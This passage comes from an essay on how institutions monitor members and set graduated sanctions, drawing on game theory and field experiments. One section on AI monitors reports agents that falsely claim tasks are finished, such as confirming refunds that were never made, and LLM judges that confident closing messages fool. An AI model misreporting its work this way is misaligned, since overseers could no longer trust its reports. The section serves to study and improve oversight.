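The rewards did not make the reports less accurate, even though Fiorin paid for every reported absence without checking it. But participants reported few colleagues in any condition, and even the group that reported most named a given colleague as absent only 2.7% of the time. The true absence rate for that week is unknown, but the unannounced visit had found 28% of employees missing.

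The result may not hold elsewhere. Rewards have increased the reporting of misconduct in laboratory experiments, and Fiorin suggests this may be because the participants were anonymous and the penalties only reduced payoffs within the experiment. The Afghan teachers knew the people they were reporting, often in small communities. He also acknowledges that larger rewards might have increased reporting overall. Bocconi University, where he works, quotes his warning that monitoring by colleagues could create "an environment of distrust" in schools and the communities around them.

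The reward may also not have made up for the risk of reporting a colleague. Fiorin had promised confidentiality, but three quarters of participants thought they might face problems for reporting, and this group was about 8 percentage points less likely to report than the rest.

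## Monitors who shirk, lie or are silenced

A monitor can fail in four ways. It can report without having looked, invent a violation, hide a real one for a bribe or a friend, or stay silent for fear of reprisal, as some Afghan school employees seem to have done when colleagues were absent. In the energy grid, an auditor might clear a household without visiting it, accuse an honest household to collect a reward, take a bribe to overlook a full battery, or say nothing about the battery because the owner could retaliate. The institution receives only a report, or no report, and cannot tell which of these happened. The remedies differ, and a remedy for one failure can make another worse.

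### Paying for a report that nobody can check

Rahman's *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010; final version 2012) starts with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. Ann is too busy to count the money herself, so only Bob knows whether he counted it and what he found. If she pays him the same wage whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to count. If she adds a bonus for each mismatch he reports, he can report one every night without opening the till. A bonus for reporting no mismatch fails in the same way. Alechina and colleagues could pay their monitors for each violation only because a monitor had to show everyone the offending post.

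In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till herself. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports none. Bob doesn't know which kind of night it is until he has counted the money.

### Robinson and Friday

Rahman works this out for a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Working costs Friday 1, and checking on him costs Robinson 1. The principal, who employs both, secretly tells Friday to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise. With probability σ, the principal also tells Robinson to check. Robinson then reports that Friday worked or that he shirked, and the principal pays him

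1/μ if he reports work and Friday's instruction was to work

1/(1 − μ) if he reports shirking and Friday's instruction was to shirk

and nothing if the report and the instruction differ. If Friday's instruction is to work nine times out of ten, the two payments are 1.11 and 10. Robinson can do one of three things:

| What Robinson does | Average pay | Effort saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports the truth | 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 0 | 2 |
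| Rests and always reports work | 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rests and always reports shirking | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each payment is worth 1 on average, and Robinson can collect both only if he knows what Friday did. If he rests and guesses, he collects only one but saves effort worth 1, so resting earns him no more than checking. If the principal raises both payments by 10%, checking is worth 2.2 and resting 2.1, so Robinson strictly prefers to check.

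Friday receives 1/σ, where σ is the probability that Robinson checks, if Friday was told to work, Robinson was told to check, and Robinson reports that Friday worked. If Robinson checks one time in five, the payment is 5, which is worth 1 on average and covers Friday's cost of working.

The principal can move μ towards 1 and σ towards 0, so that Friday almost always works and Robinson seldom has to check, but the payments then grow without limit. At μ = 0.99, Robinson must receive 100 for correctly reporting that Friday shirked. The principal cannot set μ to exactly 1, because if Friday always worked, Robinson would know what to report without looking.

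The energy grid plants a shortfall in one of every hundred audits and pays the monitor 50 for each one it finds. Adding a payment of 0.505 for each correct report of compliance turns this scheme into Rahman's contract. Without that payment, a monitor could accuse every household without looking and collect the 50 whenever it happened to be right. A monitor that looks now earns 1 per audit on average, twice what the audit costs it. The pool has to pay this surplus because a monitor that never looks can now earn 0.5 by clearing every household.

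If a household withholds without being told to, a monitor earns nothing for reporting it, because the household's instruction was to contribute. The monitor still does better to report. If 10% of the households that should contribute are cheating, about one shortfall in eleven is planted, so reporting a shortfall is worth about 4.6 on average and denying it about 0.5. But checking earns the monitor less than it would if no household cheated, so the payments must be about 11% higher to keep checking worthwhile.

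The pool also loses whatever the worker would have produced during each planted violation. Rahman suggests that the principal could instead ask the worker to do something harmless, such as change the colour of his socks. The grid could ask a household to set a dial beside its battery to a secret number, and pay the auditor for reporting the number. This would prove that the auditor had visited, but the auditor's pay would no longer depend on what it said about the battery, so a small bribe could change that part of the report.

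Organisations already use planted violations, though rarely with payments as exact as these. Rahman cites the American airport security agency, which superimposes images of bombs on its inspectors' screens. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in.

### When the monitor and the worker talk

The contract fails if Friday tells Robinson what his instruction was. Robinson can then rest and still give the matching report, which leaves him with 3 instead of 2. Friday can shirk when he should work and still be paid, because Robinson vouches for him. Rahman concedes that his contracts are not proof against collusion. He notes that the two could also settle into ignoring each other's messages, and he adjusts the payments so that Friday gains nothing by telling Robinson the truth. But no payments in this two-person case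 can stop Robinson from buying the information. Rahman says that with a second worker, the principal can provide incentives that withstand collusion.

Software agents can exchange messages with almost no effort, so an open institution should expect households to warn auditors. It can make this harder by choosing the auditor at random just before the visit, so that the household does not know whom to warn. Selling the information when the auditor arrives would still be possible.

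Someone must also issue the instructions and keep them secret. The economists Alchian and Demsetz (1972) proposed making the monitor the owner, who keeps whatever is left after paying the workers. Rahman objects that an owner who pays Friday according to his own report gains by understating what Friday did. Friday cannot issue the instructions either, because he would be choosing what Robinson has to detect and would save money by making Robinson's report wrong. A pool without an owner would need a third member to issue them, or a program that draws them at random and reveals them after the monitor reports.

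### Reports that give the reporter away

Rahman's workers can share information with the monitor but do not threaten it. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies an agent who threatens the monitor. The monitor sees without effort whether the agent is corrupt and sends the institution a report. The agent never sees the report, but he does see whether the institution intervenes, for instance by opening an investigation. He can announce in advance that he will retaliate against the monitor if the institution intervenes.

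If the institution investigates whenever it receives a report and never otherwise, the agent can infer from an investigation that the monitor reported him. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's example, the agent gains 5 from corruption and loses 10 if the institution investigates, while the monitor gains 4 if her truthful report leads to an investigation. The agent can silence her by threatening to do her 4 units of harm if he is investigated. He loses nothing by making the threat, because she keeps quiet and he never has to carry it out. Under this policy, the most responsive one possible, the agent is corrupt and the monitor doesn't report him.

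The remedy is to investigate some agents whom nobody has reported. The agent then has to carry out his threat after some investigations that the monitor did not cause, because otherwise she would have no reason to believe it. In the example, the agent loses 20 for each unit of harm he does to the monitor. Suppose the institution investigates half of the agents whom monitors report and 5.2% of the others. The agent must now threaten about 4.3 units of harm, and he would lose about 87 each time he carried out the threat. He would have to do so in 5.2% of rounds, losing 4.5 per round on average, and the investigations themselves would lose him another 0.5. These losses cancel his whole gain of 5. If he makes no threat, the monitor reports him and he loses 10 half the time, which is also an average loss of 5.

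The monitor's protection depends on the ratio between the rates at which the institution investigates reported and unreported agents. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this ratio the information content of an intervention. In the example, a corrupt agent silences the monitor whenever the ratio is above 9.7. To keep monitors willing to speak, an institution that investigates every report must therefore also investigate 10.3% of unreported agents, while one that investigates half of its reports needs to investigate only 5.2%. Investigating half of the reports thus halves the needless investigations of honest agents. The reduction is much smaller if the institution cares only about deterrence, because it can deter corruption by investigating every report and 5.4% of other agents, although an agent who was corrupt anyway would silence the monitor.

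The necessary rate depends heavily on how much an agent loses by retaliating. If the agent lost 2 instead of 20 for each unit of harm it did to the monitor, the institution would have to investigate 22% of unreported agents. People who retaliate often take a risk. A program may be able to retaliate while losing little, for example by refusing to pass on another agent's messages, so an open network could need a lot of random investigation.

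A pool that audits 10% of its members by lottery already protects accusers if members cannot tell a lottery audit from one that follows a report. An institution loses this protection if it publishes its reason for each audit or names the accuser when a member appeals.

### What silence means

An absence of reports may mean that nobody is cheating or that people are afraid to report it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel attribute the 99.1% share of positive ratings on the auction site eBay to threats of retaliation. They also prove that a given number of reports under a single policy is consistent with any level of corruption, because the institution does not know what its monitors want or fear.

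An institution can learn more by changing its policy. If it raises both rates of investigation in the same proportion, monitors are as well hidden as before, so their reports can change only if agents' behaviour has changed. More investigation can only make agents more honest. If monitors report 8% of agents before the change and 5% afterwards, at least 3% of agents must have stopped cheating. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore advise institutions to provide enough cover for monitors to complain, and only then to scale up enforcement while keeping the ratio between the two rates fixed.

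This inference holds even if some monitors maliciously report honest agents. But the cover that protects honest monitors also protects malicious ones, and a policy that investigates honest agents more often gives them less reason to stay honest. An agent that expects to be investigated whether or not it cheats may decide to cheat.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested this kind of cover in phone surveys that asked 2,245 workers at two garment plants in Bangladesh about harassment by supervisors. For some workers, the survey recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, so a leaked complaint would not prove that the worker had complained. Compared with direct questioning, this raised reports of physical harassment by 290% (from 1.5% of workers), of sexual harassment by 271% (from 1.8%) and of threats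 by 45% (from 9.9%). Removing the names of work teams and supervisors from the records, or chatting with workers to build trust, had only weak effects.

The institution can correct for the complaints it added. If the computer turns 20% of answers into complaints and 28% of all recorded answers are complaints, then 10% of workers complained, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. An older method, in which respondents roll a die and answer "yes" on certain numbers, gives the same protection if everyone follows the instructions. But frightened respondents ignore the die and answer "no", which makes each remaining "yes" more incriminating and fewer people willing to give one.

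Because of this protection, a single recorded complaint is not good evidence against anyone. It could justify an audit but not a fine. A rule that required two complaints would have missed most cases at the plants. In a work team where one worker reported physical harassment, the chance that another did too was 14%, and for sexual harassment it was 8%.

### Comparing monitors with one another

In some pools several monitors can observe the same thing, and the institution can pay each one according to how its report compares with the others'. Economists call this peer prediction. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) traces it to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, and explains that researchers developed it mainly to collect online opinions on questions that have no objective answer.

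The simplest version pays two monitors when their reports agree. Suppose each runs the cheap check from earlier, which flags 80% of cheats and 5% of honest members, and their errors are independent. If 10% of members cheat, then when one monitor's check raises a flag, the other's does too 53% of the time, so the monitor is more likely to be paid if it reports the flag. If only 5% cheat, the figure falls to 39%, and the monitor is more likely to be paid if it denies the flag. Paying for agreement therefore discourages accurate reports of rare events, and cheating is rare in a pool that works well.

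The institution can correct this by paying monitors more when they agree on a rare report. If 5% of members cheat, checks flag 8.75% of members, so the institution could pay 1/0.0875, or 11.4, when both monitors accuse a member and 1/0.9125, or 1.1, when both clear one. A monitor whose check flags a member then expects to earn 4.5 for reporting the flag and 0.7 for denying it. A monitor whose check finds nothing expects 1.0 for reporting that and 0.7 for a false accusation. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) develops payments of this kind.

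These payments still allow a worse outcome, called the uninformative equilibrium, in which all monitors send the same report whatever they saw, and the institution pays for reports that tell it nothing. If both monitors always accuse, each receives 11.4 every time, against an average of 1.3 for honest reporting. Neither gains by deviating alone, because a monitor whose report doesn't match the other's earns nothing. Two monitors that clear everyone without looking receive 1.1 each, which beats honest reporting if a check costs more than about 0.24.

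Monitors can settle on uninformative verdicts without conspiring. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) models agents that pay each other for agreement. Each agent must turn a graded impression, such as the quality of an essay, into a verdict of high or low, and adjusts its cut-off to match the others. Under fairly general conditions, the cut-offs drift until everyone gives the same verdict regardless of quality.

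Designers have tried to make the uninformative equilibrium unprofitable. *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (2018) proposes a warning signal that detects when all workers give the same answer and cuts their scores to zero. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), identical reports earn nothing for anyone except the first to report, although sending them remains an equilibrium. When every member of a pool complies, honest monitors also send identical reports, so a rule against uniformity would stop their pay even though the institution is working.

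Evidence from people is limited. The 2016 paper on the origins of peer prediction cites laboratory experiments in which participants did not always tell the truth. It notes that the task took little effort and that the experimenters explained only the payoffs, whereas a real institution would also urge people to be honest.

An institution that can sometimes establish the truth may not need to compare monitors' reports with one another. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares a scheme that pays monitors only according to how their reports match the truth in occasional spot checks with one that also uses peer prediction, which compares monitors' reports, for the unchecked ones. Under conditions that the paper calls very natural, spot checks alone need no more access to the truth, and often less, to make honest reporting the best choice. Unlike peer prediction,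 they also make honesty the best choice whatever the other monitors do.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat used spot checks on monitors who had reason to hide violations. In 1996 Gujarat became the first Indian state to introduce third-party environmental audits. The plants hired and paid their own auditors, as companies do in most countries, and an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board suspected the reports were unreliable and approached researchers in 2009.

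Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in 2013. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research network to which the four belong, the sample was 473 industrial plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers assigned 233 of them at random to a new audit system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

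1. A random draw, and not the plant, decided which auditor a plant got.
2. The auditors' pay came from a common pool.
3. Independent back-checkers measured pollution again, with the same technology and standard procedures, and compared their readings with the auditors'.
4. From the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accurate reports.

J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to submit a false reading. The plants they audited cut their air and water pollution emissions by 28%, and most of the drop came from the most polluting plants. The experiment reformed the audits but did not change the pollution limits, so the plants were responding to the prospect of truthful reports. In 2015 the board reformed the system across the state, using software that assigns auditors at random so that neither auditors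 nor officials can choose who audits whom.

The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so comparing the two groups of plants cannot show how much each one contributed. The four changes address different failures. Random assignment and common pay removed the auditor's reason to please the plant, but an auditor on a fixed fee could still have stayed at home. The back-checks and the bonus gave auditors a reason to take the measurements.

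Back-checks worked in Gujarat partly because auditors had to report a number. An auditor who invents a pollution reading is unlikely to match the back-checker's. If the energy grid asks its auditors only whether a household complied, and 10% of households cheat, an auditor who stays home and clears everyone is right 90% of the time. With one audit in ten back-checked, the grid would expose 1% of that auditor's reports. Since skipping an audit saves 0.5, the penalty for a wrong report would have to be 50 to deter this. If every household complied, back-checks would never expose the auditor. The grid can avoid this problem by asking for the battery's exact charge, which nobody can guess reliably. Asking for the charge costs less than planting violations, and a household cannot defeat it by revealing a secret instruction, though it could still tell the auditor the charge.

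### AI systems as monitors

Open networks increasingly use a language model as the monitor, which reads an account of what an agent did and judges whether the agent broke the rules. Unlike a human monitor, a model does not get bored and cannot be threatened through its family, but it can make systematic errors. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 cases, pairing each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, such as insecure code or an answer that games its evaluation, with an acceptable response to the same request. It measured each model's miss rate (the share of misbehaviour the model failed to flag) and false alarm rate (the share of acceptable responses the model flagged).

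Most models that missed fewer violations also raised more false alarms. Models with openly published weights consistently missed more violations than proprietary ones. Yang and colleagues then trained a small open model on 153,581 further examples. It improved mainly on the kinds of misbehaviour it had seen in training, and not reliably on others. Half of the cases in their test were violations, but where cheating is rare, most flags can be false, as with the cheap check. A monitor that performs well on the test could therefore still need every flag audited.

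Using several AI monitors does not necessarily help. *AutoMonitor-Bench* judged models one at a time, but *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) uses AI judges to grade other models' reasoning about legislation and discusses the effects of similarity between them. It cites evidence that models favour their own output, which is a reason to have one company's model judge another's. It also warns that if commercial models learn from similar data, the monitor may miss the most common failures. Two such monitors could agree on a wrong report without any incentive to do so.

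*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to models. An "expert" model predicts one model's answer twice, once after seeing a second model's answer and once without it. The method scores the second model by how much its answer improves the prediction. This rewards information rather than mere agreement, but a mistake that both models learned from the same data would also raise the score.

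AI monitors can also rely too much on what the monitored agent says about itself. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that report a task as finished when it is not, such as a customer-service agent that confirms a refund that does not appear in the database. The first dataset contained 9,876 attempts at airline, retail and telecom tasks by eight model families. Advani classified 616 of the 1,730 failures as false claims of success, using word patterns that agreed with human judgement in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

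Five language models then judged a sample of the records under five sets of instructions. Advani scored them by how often a judge would rate a random false claim as more suspicious than a random genuine success, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. No combination of model and instructions scored above 0.65, even when the judge received the full task specification. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. A second set of records contained only the agents' actions, with no closing messages. The best score on that set was 0.54, and the judges seemed to treat long sequences of actions as a sign of success.

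A simple statistical classifier that counts words and phrases scored 0.83 on the first set, on tasks it had not seen in training. It scored 0.95 on the second set, where it counted actions. For the same number of flagged records, the classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge. But they had learned from labelled examples of the same kind of work, which a new institution would not have. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

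The largest difference in Advani's results was between settings. False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where a simulated customer had access to the device under repair and could see whether the fix had worked. An agent may have less opportunity to claim success falsely when someone else can check the result independently, much as the Gujarat auditors' false readings became rare once somebody else was measuring the same chimneys. Advani cautions that one such setting is too few to establish the cause.

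## Why sanctions start small and rise

Even an honest monitor can be wrong, so an institution has to decide how heavily to penalize members based on reports it cannot fully trust. Ostrom found that lasting institutions usually started with light penalties. This is puzzling because a light penalty is often smaller than the gain from cheating, so a member who compared only the two would keep cheating.

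### Rising with the harm or with the record

A penalty can rise with the harm done, so a household in the energy grid that withholds 0.9 units gets a larger penalty than one that withholds 0.1. It can also rise with the member's record, so a third shortfall brings a larger penalty than a first one of the same size. Ostrom's principle mentions the seriousness and context of an offence but, as Donna and Espín-Sánchez (2024) note in *Water Theft As Social Insurance*, not repetition.

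Later writers often still include repetition. In *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, Li, Liu and Tu (2026) model a graduated sanction as a function that increases with the number of past offences. Pitt and colleagues' software also counts offences. If only the count matters, a member who takes a hundredth of a unit too much three times is a worse offender than one who empties the pool once. An argument for scaling sanctions with the seriousness of an offence may therefore not support scaling them with repetition, or vice versa.

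### Findings that may be wrong

Suppose the grid checks each member in a random 10% of rounds, using the check that flags 80% of cheats and 5% of honest members, and treats every flag as a finding. In each round, a member that always cheats has an 8% chance of a finding and an honest member has a 0.5% chance. Over 100 rounds, 39% of honest members receive at least one finding (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰), but only 1.4% receive three or more. A member that always cheats receives its first finding after 12.5 rounds on average and its third after 37.5.

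| The pool excludes a member at its | Honest members excluded within 100 rounds | Average rounds until a constant cheat is out | Cheat's gain by then | Loss to the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First finding | 39% | 12.5 | 10 | 22.5 |
| Second finding | 9% | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Third finding | 1.4% | 37.5 | 30 | 67.5 |

Waiting for the third finding before excluding anyone spares almost all the honest members, but the cheat stays three times as long and does three times the damage. The strict rule also deters more. A patient member loses up to 19 units if excluded, and withholding raises its chance of a finding by 7.5 percentage points. Under the strict rule, it would therefore lose 1.4 units on average to gain 0.8. If the first two findings bring no penalty, a member with a clean record risks almost nothing by withholding.

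Li and colleagues argue against permanent punishment because of the risk of error. In theory, a group can sustain cooperation by agreeing to end it for good after any breach, a strategy called grim trigger. In the linear game of ten, this works if members value the next round at least 44% as much as the present one. But the check above would wrongly flag at least one of ten honest members in 4.9% of rounds, so cooperation would end after about 20 rounds on average even if no one cheated.

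A member's count of findings becomes less reliable evidence of cheating as time passes. If findings never expire, 88% of honest members have three or more after 1,000 rounds. If one member in ten cheats constantly, a member with two findings in ten rounds has a 94% chance of being a constant cheat. For a member with two findings in 100 rounds, the chance is only about 1%, since a constant cheat would have about eight by then.

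These figures also assume that errors are independent. A household with a shaded roof, which the check always flags, reaches its third finding after 30 rounds on average, sooner than the constant cheat does. A rising scale protects members from occasional false findings, but not from a check that wrongly flags them every time. The institution can protect those households by auditing members before the penalty becomes serious. It would audit few honest members, because only 9% of them reach a second finding within 100 rounds.

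### Excusing members with a good record

The economist George Stigler suggested in 1970 that first offenders may have offended by accident. Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, turned this idea into a rule. His examples include a taxpayer who forgets to declare some income and a driver whose headlight has just failed. Society sees the offence but cannot tell whether it was deliberate. If the situation arises only once, society must either punish every offender, including those who offended by accident, or punish nobody and accept deliberate offences.

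If the situation repeats indefinitely, society can do better by looking at each person's record. Let e be the rate at which a careful person offends by accident. After t rounds, society punishes a new offence only if the person's past rate of offending is above

e + √(2k · e(1 − e) · ln ln t / t), with k slightly above 1

The second term is a margin for bad luck, and it shrinks as the record grows. Rubinstein proved that, with this margin, a person who never offends deliberately is punished only a finite number of times, and nobody can raise their long-run average payoff by offending deliberately. The margin has to shrink at the right speed. If it stayed fixed, people could keep adding deliberate offences at a rate of half the margin forever, with almost no punishment. If there were no margin, society would keep punishing careful people whose rate of accidental offences happened to be slightly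 above average.

Applied to false findings in the grid, where e is 0.5%, the rule gives these limits:

| Rounds so far | Findings an honest member expects | Most earlier findings a member can have and still be excused a new one | Share of rounds a member could cheat and stay near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 9 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 64 | 2% |

After 100 rounds, the rule punishes a member's third finding, as the lenient rule above does. As the record grows, it allows more findings in total but in a smaller share of rounds. The rule is weak in the early rounds because Rubinstein assumes that people care only about their average payoff over an endless future, which a stretch of cheating at the start doesn't change. A member who expects to stay for 100 rounds could cheat in about 16 of them. The institution must also know the accident rate, which is much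 higher for a household with a shaded roof than for its neighbours.

### Members in need

Some members break a rule deliberately but for good reason. Donna and Espín-Sánchez studied Mula, a town in south-eastern Spain where farmers had to pay cash for irrigation water at a weekly auction. In a drought, a farmer without cash could steal water or let his trees wither. A tribunal of elected water owners judged the thefts. In Donna and Espín-Sánchez's model, the judges cannot tell whether a farmer is temporarily in need or permanently greedy. A small first fine lets the needy farmer save his trees, and the threat of larger fines later stops the greedy one from stealing whenever he likes.

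The small fine also deters farmers who have not yet stolen, because after a first offence any later theft brings a larger fine. Suppose a pool catches every theft, and fines a member 0.5 units for the first and 8 for each later one. Stealing gains a member 0.8 in an ordinary round and 5 in a drought, which comes in 5% of rounds. A member who steals in an ordinary round nets 0.3 after the fine. If it waits and steals in the next round instead, it can expect 0.51 (0.05 × 4.5 + 0.95 × 0.3). It therefore steals only in a drought or in what it expects to be its last round.

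If all members were like this one, a flat fine of 1 would work better, because it would deter ordinary theft but still allow theft in every drought. The rising scale helps when some members gain more from stealing. A member who gains 2 by stealing in any round would keep stealing under a flat fine of 1. A flat fine above 2 would deter that member, but it would charge a member in need more than four times the small first fine. Under the rising scale, the member who gains 2 steals once and stops. But the member in need also gets the small fine only once, so the scale helps it through only one drought unless the institution clears old records.

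At Mula, judges fined repeat offenders more than first offenders, but the evidence is thin because the records contain only seven repeat cases among 175 convictions in 97 years. The argument for starting small also depends on detection. A flooded field is easy to see, so a farmer who stole water could expect a fine. In the energy grid, where a cheat has an 8% chance of being found in violation, a household in need can already withhold at little risk, so the size of the first fine hardly matters to it.

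### A reminder and a sign that others are watched

In 1906 the Mula tribunal fined a group of first offenders two pesetas each and warned them that the next fine would be larger. The average fine was five pesetas, about a day's wage. According to Ostrom, a low first fine reminds the offender of the rule and shows that the monitors are doing their job and are likely to catch others who break it.

This reassurance matters if members comply only when others do. Ostrom took the idea from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who called it "quasi-voluntary compliance" in her work on taxation. Taxpayers choose to pay, although the state can coerce those who refuse, and they keep paying as long as they trust the state and other taxpayers to do their part. Ostrom thought a large fine on someone with an unusual problem could make them resentful and unwilling to keep complying.

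The legal scholar Dana (2001), in *Rethinking the Puzzle of Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, suggested that punishment also teaches people which acts are wrong. Miceli (2023) later formalized this idea in *Expressive Law and Escalating Penalties*. If punishment teaches this, a first offender may not have known the act was wrong, but a repeat offender has already been taught that it is.

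News of a finding can alarm members as well as reassure them, because it shows that someone may have been cheating. If one of the ten members thinks there is a 20% chance that one of the other nine always cheats, hearing of a finding against one of them should raise that estimate to about 40%. A member who already believed that others were cheating undetected may be reassured, but one who had trusted them may stop contributing. The argument also applies only to members who care whether others comply. A program that maximises only its own payoff in the linear game gains 0.8 by withholding, whatever the others do, so a reminder won't affect its choice unless the reminder changes the expected penalty.

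### Members who respond differently to penalties

Members may also differ in how closely they follow their own interests. Iwasa and Lee (2013), in *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*, studied fines that grow with the size of the offence. According to Zosh, Pape and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning*, they found that such fines work best when false reports are rare and members differ in how sensitive they are to differences in payoff. One possible explanation is that a careful member will comply under almost any adequate fine, while a careless one will sometimes fall short whatever the fine. If the fine grows with the harm, the careless member pays little for a small lapse and has a reason to avoid a large one.

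Frequent false findings strengthen the earlier argument for penalties based on the offender's record, but they weaken Iwasa and Lee's argument for penalties based on the harm done. Couto, Pacheco and Santos (2020) say in *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment* that Iwasa and Lee's model also leaves out the cost of punishing.

*Strict or Graduated Punishment* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) simulates 2,500 players who contribute to a shared pool in groups of four and then fine one another, at a cost to themselves. A strict player imposes the full fine on anyone whose contribution is below the strict player's threshold and almost nothing on anyone above it. A graduated player's fine falls gradually as the contribution rises. Players with low scores are more likely to die, and the offspring of others replace them.

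Strict punishment led to more cooperation when players always met the same neighbours. Neighbours who fell short of a player's threshold received the full fine, so contributions and thresholds rose together. Graduated punishment did better when players met random partners. Strict players then often gave up the full amount of payoff needed to fine someone they might never meet again, while graduated players gave up less to fine those who had contributed most of what they wanted. Shimao and Nakamaru infer that strict punishment suits small, fixed groups and graduated punishment suits fluid ones.

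An open institution, which members can join and leave, looks more like the second case. But in the main simulations, each fine reduced its target's payoff by ten times as much as the punisher's, and players benefited from harming others because a player's death left a place to fill. Neither assumption fits an institution that pays a monitor and imposes fines in its own name. Shimao and Nakamaru also based the size of each fine on the shortfall, and left the punishment of repeat offenders to future research.

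Couto and colleagues tried a third kind of scale, in which the fine grows with the number of members who fail to contribute. Each group has to reach a minimum number of contributions or risk losing everything. When that risk was low, groups succeeded more than three times as often if the fines and the taxes that paid for enforcement both rose in this way than if both were fixed. Such a scale suits a pool where one missing contribution does little harm. It would fail in the linear game, because a lone cheat would face the smallest fine but still gain 0.8, however many others contribute.

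The best fines also depend on what happens to the money. Zosh and colleagues had a program search for the best fines in a simulated commons where members should harvest 2 units and could take up to 5. When the fines were lost to the group, the best ones it found were 0.99 for taking 3 units, 1.7 for taking 4 and 10 for taking 5. When the group shared out the fines, they were 0.8, 10 and 9.99. Heavy fines did less harm when shared out because the money returned to the members.

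In both cases the fine for the smallest excess stayed low. The simulated members learned by generalising from similar actions, so a heavy fine for taking 3 units would also have discouraged them from taking the permitted 2. When Zosh and colleagues removed this generalising in the version with shared fines, the fine for taking 3 units rose to nearly the maximum. An institution that punishes tiny breaches harshly may likewise discourage members from doing things it allows.

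### Leaving members something to lose

Stigler observed that if the law cuts off a thief's hand for stealing five dollars, he might as well steal 5,000. Such a law lacks what economists call marginal deterrence, a reason to choose the smaller offence over the larger one. In the grid, suppose the penalty for a finding is 10.7 units however much the household withheld, and the check flags small and large shortfalls equally often. Withholding 0.3 units gains 0.24 and raises the expected penalty by 0.8, for a loss of 0.56. Withholding the whole unit gains 0.8 and raises the expected penalty by the same 0.8, so the household breaks even. A household that is going to break the rule anyway should therefore withhold everything.

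The same reasoning applies to repeated offences. A member who has already offended has a reason to return to compliance only if the institution can still increase the penalty.

Exclusion also ends the member's contributions. In the linear game this does not harm the others, because the product and the number of shares shrink together. But many pools have fixed costs. If the grid's wiring costs 5 units a round to maintain, each of ten members pays 0.5. A household that withholds in one round out of ten reduces each other member's payoff by an average of 0.02 a round. Excluding it raises their share of the maintenance by about 0.06, so they are better off keeping the household.

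Early penalties can also weaken later ones. In *A Simple Theory of Increasing Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, Miceli and Bucci (2004) point out that people with a conviction earn less, so they have less to lose and it takes a heavier penalty to deter them. An open institution may be unable to impose one. If it permanently cuts an offender's allocation from 2 units to 1.5, that member will lose only 0.5 a round if excluded. The most a patient member can lose falls from 19 to 9.5, which is less than the 10.7 needed to deter it at a 10% rate of checks. The institution would have to check this member in 11.2% of rounds. A temporary sanction avoids most of this problem, because the member can still expect to regain its full allocation.

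### Models in which penalties should stay level or fall

The standard economic theory of enforcement gives no reason to punish repeat offenders more harshly. If the penalty equals the harm done, only people who gain more than that harm will offend, and this is as true of a second offence as of a first. Miceli (2012), in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties*, reviews models that extend this theory to several periods and finds that the best penalty is generally flat or falling. Polinsky and Rubinfeld, in *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, distinguish four cases by what people gain from offending twice. The second fine may need to be higher than the first in one case and lower in another, and should be the same in the other two.

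Emons (2003) found that an institution that wants to deter every offence should fine repeat offences less than first ones, because an offender can lose only so much. Suppose a member has 19 units to lose and two rounds in which it could gain 0.8 by cheating, and there are no false alarms. The institution can divide the 19 units between the fines for a first and a second finding of cheating.

| Penalty for first finding | Penalty for second finding | Chance of detection needed to deter |
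|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 4.4% |
| 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.4% |
| 3 | 16 | 27% |

Taking all 19 of a member's units at the first finding needs the fewest checks, because a member who cheats must risk a first finding before a second. A member caught once could then cheat freely, but that loss outweighs the gain from doing so. Starting small needs six times as many checks.

Emons's *Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders* finds that, when law-abiding people sometimes offend by mistake, penalties should fall with repeat offences if the gain from offending is small but rise if it is large. In this model, rising penalties make honesty more attractive rather than offending less attractive, because honest people seldom get beyond the first, light penalty.

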